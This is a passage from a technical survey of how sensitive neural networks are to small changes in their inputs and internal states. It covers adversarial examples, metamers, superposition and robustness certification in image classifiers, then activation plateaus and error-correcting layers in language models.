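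A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, implies that for any classifier with an error rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, even if the boundary is curved. If σ is 0.1, the error rate must be below Φ(−10), or about 10⁻²³, for a typical noisy copy to be at least 1 away from the nearest error. No test with random samples could confirm such a low rate. However, the theorem does not limit how far the clean image can be from an error.

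### A barely altered image with another image's state

The distance to a boundary depends on both the map f from input to state and the readout g. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) showed in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* that f alone can make a network vulnerable to small input changes. They changed each colour value in a photograph by at most 10 of 255 levels, which is barely visible, and tried to bring the photograph's state in a chosen layer close to that of an unrelated photograph.

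In one network, altering an image to resemble an unrelated photograph in the last hidden layer reduced the distance between their states to an average of 12% of its original value. In an early layer, the distance fell to 66%. For 100 random pairs altered to match in the last hidden layer, the network assigned the altered image the unrelated photograph's class in 95 cases and the original's class in none.

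The altered images' states also looked typical. They were often the nearest neighbours of the states they were made to match, and they fitted the spread of natural states nearby. A readout that uses only this layer can hardly correct the mistake, because it would have to give different outputs for two almost identical states.

These coincidences are mostly specific to one network. On average, other networks also misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the intended class. The method was less reliable for low-resolution pictures and hand-drawn characters. It also often failed in the last hidden layer of a network that had been retrained to recognise photographic styles.

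### Different images with the same output

A network can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same response to inputs that differ in ways that matter. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) studied this with a network that can run backwards, so its final vector keeps all the information in the input image. The vector has as many entries as the image. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the readout uses only 1,000 of these entries, one score for each class.

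Jacobsen and colleagues combined the scores from one image with the ignored entries from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image. The new image looked like the second image to a person but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The network was about as accurate as ordinary ones, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18. A similar experiment with ResNet-152, which cannot run backwards, produced images whose scores matched approximately.

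Some invariance is unavoidable because a thousand scores cannot record everything in a photograph, and invariance to noise is useful. The invariance here is excessive because the ignored entries contain information about the class. In one experiment, a classifier trained only on those entries was more accurate than the network's own readout.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. Once a few features are enough for this, the network gains little from using others. To test the idea, they added a second clue to images of handwritten digits, using either the position of a single pixel or the background texture to indicate the digit. A standard ResNet made no errors with the clues present. It misclassified 74% of the digits when the researchers removed the pixel and 88% when they shuffled the textures.

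They then changed the objective to also penalise any information about the class in the ignored entries. In the reversible network, this lowered the error rate from 57% to 35% on images without the pixel, and from 74% to 60% on images with shuffled textures. The large remaining errors suggest the new objective only partly solves the problem.

### Metamers

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created metamers for artificial networks. They adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same state in one layer as a natural image or sound. In a network without feedback, all later layers then also respond almost identically, because they receive nearly the same state.

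Volunteers sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers well, but their accuracy fell to near chance for metamers from the last layers of all ten vision networks tested. The networks still assigned the original class. In a task where listeners had to identify one of 793 words, recognition also fell markedly for metamers from the late layers of two speech networks. Networks trained without labels showed the same problem, so it does not come only from training on categories.

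Feather and colleagues required only that people recognise a metamer as the same kind of thing as the original, because people can notice many differences that are irrelevant to naming an object. They also checked that the states matched closely, with correlations near 1, and found that how closely they matched did not explain which metamers people could recognise.

Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers as people did. If the task required a network to ignore these differences, other networks trained on it should ignore them too. Much of the invariance therefore seems specific to each network. However, many late-layer metamers look like noise, so a network may rarely receive such inputs in normal use.

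Feather and colleagues also found that the recognisability of a network's metamers is partly separate from its vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. Some changes to the networks made metamers easier to recognise without improving robustness. A network can be both too sensitive and too invariant, because the pullback metric can be large along some directions in input space and zero along others.

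### Is the network too linear?

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that adversarial perturbations work because networks behave too much like linear functions. Many tiny input changes then add up, as in the readout with 10,000 weights. Measurements by Fawzi and Ford and their colleagues support this, since the distances to errors are close to what flat boundaries would predict.

*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) measured how much a chosen input change grows between the input and output of networks that classify photographs of food. The growth factor stayed fairly stable when the size of the input change varied by three orders of magnitude, as it would in a linear map. In ResNet-18, for one set of changes, the root-mean-square change per entry was about 747 times larger at the output than at the input.

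The overall growth factor ranged only from 781 to 893 across networks with 18 to 152 layers. If each layer multiplied the difference by as much as in ResNet-18, 152 layers would multiply it by about 10²⁴. These networks have skip connections and normalisation, which together also prevent exponential growth in random networks.

Linearity explains only part of what Sabour and colleagues found. They replaced the network with a linear approximation, based on its Jacobian at the original image, and repeated their search. With the approximation, the altered image's state never came closer to its target than 80% of the original distance. With the real network, it reached 50% or less in most of the layers tested. Both results can hold if changing the class takes only a short step across a nearby boundary, which a linear approximation describes well, while imitating another image's state takes a much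 longer step.

A linear account predicts that the boundary is √n times farther away in a random direction than in the worst direction, but it does not predict either distance. For example, if the readout with 10,000 weights had to move by 50 before its choice switched, even a worst-case change of 0.01 per input would not switch it.

### Predictive but fragile features

Another explanation is that training data contain patterns that do predict the class but that small changes can reverse. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) attributes this explanation to 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues. Training a network only for accuracy does not stop it from using these patterns.

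An example modelled on work by Tsipras and colleagues shows how this could happen. Suppose each of 10,000 inputs averages 0.03 for class A and −0.03 for class B, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. One such input is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000, divided by 100, averages 3 for class A and −3 for class B, with a standard deviation of 1. Its sign therefore gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. If someone shifts every input by 0.06 towards the wrong class, the averages swap and a readout based on this sign is right only 0.1% of the time. Suppose there is also an input that is 1 or −1 and indicates the correct class 95% of the time. A readout that uses only this input is less accurate on clean data but unaffected by a shift of 0.06.

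The digit experiments by Jacobsen and colleagues show that networks rely on convenient clues, even a single pixel. Kong and colleagues provide indirect support, because their networks trained against adversarial perturbations had fewer units that responded most to the finest stripes.

However, some evidence is hard to explain this way. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task in which they could approximate unlimited training data. They found adversarial perturbations almost everywhere, but 90% of the errors disappeared when they allowed only altered images that the task itself could produce. Most of the errors therefore depended on directions in which the data do not vary, where the training data cannot contain a predictive pattern. This result comes from one controlled task, so the proportion may differ for photographs.

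Sabour and colleagues also repeated their search in networks with random weights, which have learned no features. The altered image's state in the last hidden layer again ended up at 12% of its original distance from the target when the weights were chosen to be perpendicular to one another, and at 26% with ordinary random weights. The architecture alone can therefore make such collisions possible, although a random network has no meaningful classes to confuse.

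### Superposition

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions are not exactly perpendicular. Researchers call this *superposition*. If feature i has activity a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, the state is the sum of all a_i v_i, and a readout of feature j gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i),

where the sum runs over all the other features. It represents interference. On natural inputs, it usually stays small because only a few features are active.

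Suppose the direction for "dog" has a cosine of 0.1 or −0.1 with the directions of 100 unrelated features. If each of these features changes by 0.1 with a random sign, the readout of "dog" typically changes by 0.1. If the signs match those of the cosines, the readout changes by 1. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear readout, but here the nonzero cosines also explain why features unrelated to dogs have any weight at all.

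Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small networks that had to identify which class had the most evidence in the input. The networks represented the input in fewer dimensions than there were classes. Because the correct answer is easy to calculate, the researchers could verify that a perturbation had not changed the true class. They compared the perturbations found by a search with the best ones calculated from the feature directions. The cosine between them was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

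This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the small network is linear. Its weights determine the most effective perturbation between two classes, so a good search should find that perturbation however the weights arose. Transfer between networks is more informative. The share of perturbations that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' features became more similarly arranged. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in vision transformers trained on small photographs. Most of these transformers had an artificially narrow layer before the readout. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

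Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may even be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition. For ResNet-18, they report only the second effect. As with the steeper eigenspectra of robust networks, this result does not show that reducing superposition would make a large network robust.

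Superposition is compatible with local linearity, because interference occurs even in a fully linear network. It conflicts more with an explanation based only on patterns in the data, because it predicts that the number of dimensions matters even when the data stay the same.

### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* replaces the usual training examples with altered ones. At each step, an algorithm looks for the change within a fixed limit ε that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered input. The goal is to minimise the average of

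max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y),

where x is an input, y its correct class and δ the change. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after the worst change within ε. Because a search can miss the worst change, the measured value may be too high.

Several published defences misled researchers because they had only made harmful changes harder to find. Ford and colleagues examined these defences and found that none improved accuracy in random noise, so a simple noise test would have given an early warning. Adversarial training did improve accuracy in noise for their photograph classifier. The test can give a false alarm, since one adversarially trained digit classifier became more robust to small chosen changes without becoming more accurate in noise. In 2019, Ford and colleagues knew of no defence against small perturbations, other than adversarial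 training, that a third party had confirmed.

The method lowers ordinary accuracy, as Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018. The example with 10,000 weak inputs shows one possible reason. A network that has to withstand shifts of 0.06 cannot rely on the weak inputs, so its accuracy is 95% instead of 99.9%. The size of the drop depends on ε and on how much of the useful information is fragile.

Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling changes it was not trained on. Ford and colleagues found that it helped with blurred images but reduced accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. Such a contrast change is much larger than ε, though people can still recognise the image.

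Training a network to resist small changes can also make it too invariant, so that it ignores changes that alter the correct answer. Suppose the task is to say which of two patches is brighter, and their brightnesses are 0.51 and 0.50. A network trained to give the same answer after any change of up to 0.01 per patch must also give that answer for 0.50 and 0.51, where it is wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes of the same limited size that altered the true class.

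### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee that does not depend on how well anyone searches for harmful changes. It takes any classifier, adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ to many copies of the input, and outputs the class that the classifier chooses most often. If the true probability of that class under the noise is p, and p is above one half, no input change shorter than

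R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's output. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so the certified radius is about 0.64.

To see why, consider all the noisy images that the classifier assigns to the winning class. This region has probability p when the noise is centred on the original input. A change of length r moves the centre, which makes points ahead of it more likely and points behind it less likely. The relative gain or loss depends only on a point's position along the direction of the change. The region that loses the most probability therefore consists of all the points behind some flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. For a region with probability p, this boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the original centre. After the change it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead, so the region's probability is

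Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The probability of every other region that starts at p falls by less, so the winning class keeps its majority whatever the original classifier. With r = 0.3 in the example, the class would still have a probability of at least 75%.

The certified radius of 0.64 applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one, and it measures changes by their Euclidean length. Small shifts to many values can therefore add up to a change outside the radius. In a photograph with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, for example, shifting every value by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74.

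In practice p is unknown, so the certificate must use a lower bound estimated from samples. Even if the network runs on 100,000 noisy copies of a single input and gives them all the same class, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.99993. For σ = 0.5, this limits the certified radius to about 1.9. More noise raises the radius for a given p, but it also makes the image harder to classify, which lowers p.

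Classifying noisy images is difficult, even for a network trained on them. Ford and colleagues trained a network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. An ordinary network reached 95% on clean test images. Voting over many noisy copies of an image can correct some of the mistakes the network makes on single copies, but not those it makes on most copies.

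The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, it will give the same wrong answer for every image within the radius. And if a change within the radius turns one class into another, as with the two patches of nearly equal brightness, the classifier will give both inputs the same answer and so must be wrong about at least one of them.

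## What happens when a language model's internal state is perturbed

Experimenters test the readout g separately from f by changing the state instead of the input. In language models, they usually change the residual stream.

### Moving a state and running the remaining layers

The experimenter runs the model on a short text and records the residual-stream state h at one layer, usually an early one, and at one token position, usually the last. She then replaces h with a slightly different vector, runs the later layers, and compares the result with the undisturbed run. She can measure the Euclidean distance between the two states near the end of the network, or the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. The states at earlier positions stay the same, so any change in the result comes from this one vector.

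The simplest way to move h is to add another vector to it, but this usually changes its length as well as its direction. Many experiments therefore rotate the state. If u is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to h, the new state is

h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ u,

which has the same length as h at every angle θ. A turn of 10° moves the state by 17% of its length, and a turn of 40° moves it by 68%. Turns of this size may be too large for the Jacobian at h to predict their effect.

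### Plateaus around real states

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, perturbed the internal states of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per state. They took states from the end of ten-token texts, just after the first layer, and turned them in random directions. The token probabilities barely changed until the turn reached about 40°. This flat area around a real state is called an *activation plateau*. When they repeated the test with artificial states, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real states, the probabilities began to change immediately.

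Some flatness is expected, because a random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction a readout uses. But the same is true of the artificial states, which had no plateau, so high dimension can't be the whole explanation.

Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, warned that the result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely when given states that never occur in ordinary use. A normal distribution matches the variances and correlations of real states but not, for example, any tendency to cluster. The comparison therefore suggests that real states are special but doesn't explain why.

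### Stable regions between two prompts

If every real state has a plateau, a path from one real state to another should cross a boundary somewhere. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, followed such paths. They recorded the states A and B of two prompts after the first layer and replaced A with

A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t between 0 and 1. For each value they measured d(t), the distance between the resulting final state and the original one, and divided it by d(1), the distance at the end of the path.

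In one example, two prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and continued with either "very" or "in". The curve showing the change in output between them was flat at first, jumped, and was flat again. For two prompts that differed in whether a cloud was of "mist" or "dust", the curve was almost straight. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in different *stable regions*, within which the output changes little, and that similar prompts probably share a region.

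The scaling weakens this conclusion because each curve is drawn relative to its own final height, so a flat curve can represent a larger absolute change than a straight one. Suppose the change from "mist" to "dust" moves the final state by 10 and the change from "very" to "in" moves it by 100. If the first curve is straight, the final state has moved by 5 at the halfway point. If the second curve has reached only 8% of its final height by then, it looks flat, but the final state has moved by 8.

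Janiak and colleagues ran a broader test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models. Untrained networks gave nearly straight curves. The jump sharpened during training, and this sharpening levelled off earlier in the smaller of two OLMo models. Because every curve is scaled to rise from 0 to 1, a steeper jump means that more of the change happens at one place on the path, not that the total change is larger.

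Unrelated prompts cause another problem. The experimenters put state B at the end of prompt A, but the later layers can still attend to the rest of prompt A, so the end of the path is a hybrid that the model would not normally produce. Pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word don't have this problem.

The regions seem to be large. The path between two dissimilar prompts usually crossed one visible boundary, while hundreds or thousands of internal gates changed sign. Most of these changes evidently make little difference to the output.

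Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but named Gemma, Google's family of open models, as an exception. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report plateaus in Gemma-2-9B in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). They rotated states and did not divide each curve by the change at the end of a path, so the two findings may be compatible, but the exception remains unexplained.

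### How layers sharpen a boundary

A network can shrink differences on the plateaus and amplify them at the boundary without any single layer containing a sharp boundary. Suppose r is the fraction of the way a state has moved from A to B, and each layer turns r into 3r² − 2r³. This gentle S-shaped curve leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged and stretches small differences near the midpoint by a factor of only 1.5. A state that starts 40% of the way to B is 35% of the way after one layer, 20% after three and 3% after five. Over the same five layers, small differences at the midpoint grow by a factor of 7.6.

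Plateaus form gradually across the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. They become flatter, and their boundaries sharper, as more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement. For this reason, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed an early layer and measured the effect at a late one.

The feed-forward parts of the layers produce most of the effect in GPT-2 Large. Fixing their outputs at the average over the whole path, so that they no longer respond to the moving state, removes the plateaus, while doing the same to attention has little effect. The plateaus also appear in a version of the model without LayerNorm, the usual normalisation step. That version was made by removing LayerNorm from an ordinary GPT-2 Large through further training, so a network that never had normalisation might behave differently.

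The Jacobians of the feed-forward parts have their largest norms at the boundaries, much as image classifiers magnify differences near class boundaries. The peaks in the norm become narrower in later layers, partly because earlier layers have already pulled most of the states on the path away from the boundary, leaving only a few near it.

A disturbance can grow and still produce a plateau. If crossing the boundary moves the final state by 100, the response to a disturbance that grows from 0.1 to 1 still looks flat. This may help reconcile plateaus with the results in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied the disturbances caused by pruning, the removal of weights from a trained model. At the size typical of pruning, early layers mostly amplified these disturbances, while middle and late layers absorbed them. Small disturbances, however,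 grew in every layer. It is therefore too simple to say that each layer pulls every slightly disturbed state back to its original position.

### Basins and barriers in newer models

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. They rotated an internal state through a full circle, ran every point through several layers, and measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. This speed is the length of the vector produced by applying the layers' Jacobian to a small step along the circle. Where the speed is low, the layers pack nearby states more closely together than elsewhere.

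Real states and artificial states with the same mean and covariance both lay in regions of low speed, with peaks in speed about 90° away on either side. The speed at a state could not distinguish the two kinds. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, only real states had plateaus. The experiments used different models, and one measured the effect of a few layers while the other measured the final probabilities. Either difference could explain the different results.

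The contrast between real and artificial states appeared along a circle passing through two states. A high-speed barrier usually separated two real states, while two artificial states tended to share one low-speed region. On 128 new pairs of real states, barrier height distinguished real from artificial pairs with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. This score is the probability that a random real pair has a higher barrier than a random artificial pair, so chance would be 0.5.

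Artificial states also shrank in many layers, whereas real states usually grow slightly longer from layer to layer. After further layers, the growth of the artificial states became more like that of real states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that moves unnatural states into a more natural part of the space. The evidence for such movement is indirect, since two states can grow at the same rate in very different parts of the space. Low speed also measures compression relative to the surroundings, and does not by itself show that states move towards the centre of a basin.

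Finlayson and colleagues used steering to test whether the basins affect behaviour. They computed the mean state for English and for Chinese text at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and added the difference to states from English text. This often made the model continue in Chinese. They then compared using a single tuned steering strength with an adaptive method, which moves each state to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin.

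On 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia, the model's most likely next token was clearly not Chinese 11.2% of the time with the tuned strength and 10.6% with the adaptive method. On web text, which was not used for tuning, the figures were 8.2% and 6.6%. Choosing the best strength separately for each token, which gives an upper bound on performance, reduced the figure to 3.9% on the web text. The location of the basins therefore helps predict how far to push, but using it is only modestly better than using one well-chosen strength.

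### Error correction and the choice of direction

One proposed reason for plateaus is that they remove small errors caused by superposition, where each active feature slightly changes the readouts of others. If the network also computes with these features, the errors could otherwise accumulate from layer to layer.

A threshold would be a simple form of *error correction*. Suppose each feature has its own perpendicular direction and a layer ignores any change in a feature below 0.5. A push of length 1 along one feature passes the threshold, but a push of the same length spread equally over 100 features changes each by only 0.1, so the layer removes it completely. (Superposition makes the directions only nearly perpendicular, but the arithmetic is similar.) The theory predicts shorter plateaus in feature directions than in random ones.

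Heimersheim and Mendel tested the second prediction without knowing what the features were. The difference between two real states should involve at most a few hundred features, fewer than a random direction involves. As predicted, the output changed at a smaller angle when they turned a state towards another real state than when they turned it towards an artificial one.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from h towards another state h′ gives

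h + c(h′ − h) = (1 − c)h + ch′,

so the push removes part of the original state as well as adding something new. They replaced these directions with the difference between two states that had nothing to do with h. Such pushes changed the output less, so removing the original state had contributed to the earlier effect. With the new directions, differences between real states and differences between artificial states had almost the same effect.

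Both of the original directions were computed by subtracting h, so the subtraction alone cannot explain why the model seemed more sensitive to one than to the other. But without it, the advantage of real directions nearly vanished, and Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying he had become less confident in that result. The plateau result is less vulnerable to this problem because it came from comparing real and artificial starting states that were moved in the same kind of direction.

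### Reconstruction errors and equal distances

The choice of comparison also explains most of a puzzle about *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that these directions are the model's features. The sum never exactly equals the original state, and the difference is called the reconstruction error.

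Replacing a state in GPT-2 small's residual stream with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original state. The gap appeared in every layer. The autoencoders seemed to make small errors in unusually harmful directions.

Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the gap, but argued that a completely random direction is too easy a comparison. Real states vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model is likely to be more sensitive to directions it uses. If later layers responded to only 50 of the 768 dimensions, a completely random error would put about 6.5% of its squared length into those 50, so an error of the same length confined to them would affect those layers far more.

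A better comparison for the reconstruction errors is a push along the difference between two artificial states that match the covariance of real ones. In layer 6, such pushes had nearly the same effect as the errors. The agreement varied in other layers, so this comparison removes most of the anomaly but not all of it.

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error depends on the state being reconstructed. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original state can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Random noise that matches the covariance of real states cannot reproduce this dependence.

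Lee and Heimersheim also pushed states along single directions learned by the autoencoders. These pushes always had more effect than pushes in completely random directions. They had more effect than the covariance-matched pushes for some autoencoders and less for others, and the effect was larger for autoencoders that used fewer directions per state. Having more effect than noise is therefore weak evidence that a direction is a feature, because the result depends on the type of noise used for comparison.

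### Pure directions and mixtures

For their central comparison, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim asked whether a push along a candidate feature has more effect than a push along a mixture of two candidates, so they didn't have to choose a noise baseline. In the threshold example, the push along a single feature would have more effect, because the mixture divides its length between two features and may not pass either threshold.

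One of their three kinds of candidate was the *contrastive direction*, the average difference in state between matched prompts. For gender, they used prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these directions for concepts, natural languages and programming languages, and kept the 318 pairs of directions whose cosine was between −0.1 and 0.1.

The main experiments rotated states at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, keeping their length constant, and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short texts. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest angle at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the smaller of the two maximum distances that the pure directions reached. There is such an angle even when the distance rises steadily from the start, so the measure compares directions but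 does not establish that a plateau exists.

The analysis assumes that the effect of a displacement v depends on

w₁|d₁ · v|^p + w₂|d₂ · v|^p,

where d₁ and d₂ are the two directions, made perpendicular to each other and to the original state, and w₁ and w₂ are their sensitivities. Turning the state by θ along d₁ alone makes d₁ · v equal to ‖h‖ sin θ. If the plateau breaks at θ₁ along d₁ and at θ₂ along d₂, these two angles fix the sensitivities. For a mixture cos ψ d₁ + sin ψ d₂, the plateau-breaking angle θ then satisfies

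(sin θ cos ψ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin ψ / sin θ₂)^p = 1.

This is the equation of a *superellipse*. When p = 2, it is a circle in the rescaled coordinates, and a perturbation that mixes the two directions leaves the plateau at the same distance as one along a single direction. As p grows, the curve bulges towards a square, and mixed perturbations must be larger to leave the plateau.

The size of the effect is easiest to see if both pure directions break the plateau at the same angle. For an equal mixture, cos ψ and sin ψ are both 1/√2, and the equation gives

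sin θ / sin θ₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

For p = 2.4 this is 1.06, so the mixture must be pushed only about 6% further than a pure direction. If the plateau ended at 40° along the pure directions, it would end at about 43° along the mixture. If each direction had its own independent threshold, the mixture would have to be pushed 41% further.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an equal mixture at mean p |
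|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| Optimised for a large later effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Averaged differences between unrelated states | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The averaged differences between unrelated states are the most demanding control, because they have the covariance of real differences but no shared concept. Their exponent was close to 2. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually tilted 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The exponent for contrastive directions also stayed above 2 in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, and when the researchers varied the layers, the threshold or the measure of change.

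### What an exponent above two can establish

An exponent of 2 would make the effect depend on a quadratic form vᵀAv, like the pullback metric. Such a form cannot make the sensitivity to every feature higher than the sensitivity to every mixture. If two perpendicular features have sensitivities of 9 and 1, an equal mixture has a sensitivity of 5, which is higher than that of the weaker feature. The problem gets worse when there are more features than dimensions, because A has only as many independent directions as the space. Error correction that protects individual features therefore needs an exponent above 2.

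A large exponent does not necessarily mean that a direction is a feature. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the largest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also offer two explanations of plateaus that do not require feature-specific error correction. Training may have produced broad basins in which the model is robust, or real states may lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and the model's layers may move a state back to that surface after a small push away from it. Neither explanation obviously predicts that pure contrastive directions would end the plateau sooner than their mixtures, although the second might if the surface followed those directions.

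A quadratic response can also look like one with a larger exponent if the effects of two directions partly cancel. In rescaled coordinates, an equal mixture also goes 6% further on the tilted ellipse x² + y² − 0.22xy = 1, which differs from the superellipse with p = 2.4 by little more than 1% elsewhere. The typical fits were accurate to within 2%, so they cannot distinguish the two shapes. Repeating the test with one direction reversed would help, because the mixture would then break the plateau sooner if the shape were a tilted ellipse. Cancellation could explain the averages only if it were common among contrastive pairs but not among the controls, so it is more plausible as an objection to single pairs than to the whole result.

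The feature directions were known in a toy model that removed noise from inputs with 4,096 to 16,384 features, using only 1,024 hidden units. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with them. If language models behave similarly, exponents measured with candidate directions that only approximate the true features are too low. But the toy model's units cube their response, which suppresses small inputs much more than large ones, so its design favours single features. It serves as a check that the method can detect this kind of error correction, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on its exact values.

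### Layers that undo part of the previous layer's work

Layers of a language model also correct each other when no experimenter has disturbed the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream. Unrelated vectors would have a cosine of about zero. In five of seven model families, the cosine between neighbouring layers' vectors averaged about −0.2, which means that each layer tended to partly cancel what the previous one had added. This happened mostly in the first two thirds of the network. For layers further apart, the cosine was usually zero or positive.

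With a cosine of −0.2 and vectors of equal length, the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added, and most of what it adds points in unrelated directions. A cosine of −0.2 is still far from what chance would produce, since the cosine between random vectors in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.016. In an OLMo model, the pattern was absent early in training and appeared about a fifth of the way through, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

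To test whether the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution before it reached the second. Doubling the contribution made the second layer's output oppose it more strongly. Removing it sometimes made the second layer add a vector in the direction of the missing contribution. The response was approximately linear between removal and doubling.

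Patrawala and colleagues then used the second layer's Jacobian J to examine which parts of the first layer's contribution the second layer cancels. If a small push δ makes the second layer add λδ, the stream carries (1 + λ)δ afterwards. The push disappears when λ is −1 and grows by half when λ is 0.5. They computed values of λ from the symmetric part of J, which is the average of J and its transpose. Along the 50 directions in which the first layer's contribution was largest, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5. The second layer therefore seems to cancel some directions and reinforce others. However, these 50 directions can account for as little as 15% of the contribution's variance, so most of the contribution may behave differently.

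Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. In "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the last group of digits, and the next layer might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this idea, but it fits their finding that corrections become more frequent later in a long text and are most frequent for numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text.

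This correction cannot be the general cause of activation plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus but is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find neighbouring layers opposing each other. In the other families the two effects may be related, since the feed-forward parts do most of the cancelling and also seem to produce most of the plateaus. Patrawala and colleagues propose that the cancellation could explain why steering often needs a very strong push, since the next layer might cancel most of a weak one. They have not shown that pushes along directions the next layer does not cancel work better.

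## Whether low sensitivity goes with good generalisation

Layers that cancel small disturbances make a network's answer stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. Whether low sensitivity goes with correct answers depends on what *generalisation* means. It can mean doing well on new examples from the same source as the training data, on noisy versions of the training examples, or on examples from a different source, such as photographs from another country.

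Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. A large network can memorise photographs with randomly assigned labels. It will perform at chance on new photographs, because the labels follow no rule, yet it may still give the memorised label for a slightly grainy copy of a training photograph. The classifier that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images showed a milder version of this. It did much better on noisy training images than on noisy test images.

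For noisy versions of known examples, the link with sensitivity is almost a matter of definition. If every input receives independent noise with a small variance σ², the squared change in the output averages about

σ²‖J‖_F²,

where ‖J‖_F, the *Frobenius norm* of the Jacobian, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the three-unit network with the left patch brighter, the squared entries add up to 202, so a flicker with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each patch typically moves the state by 0.14. A network that is right about the original stays right about the copy as long as the movement is too small to cross a boundary. Whether the same network is right about new examples is an empirical question. The generalisation rank of a fixed random network relies on the same hope, since it uses noisy copies to predict performance on unseen data.

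### Sensitivity near the training data

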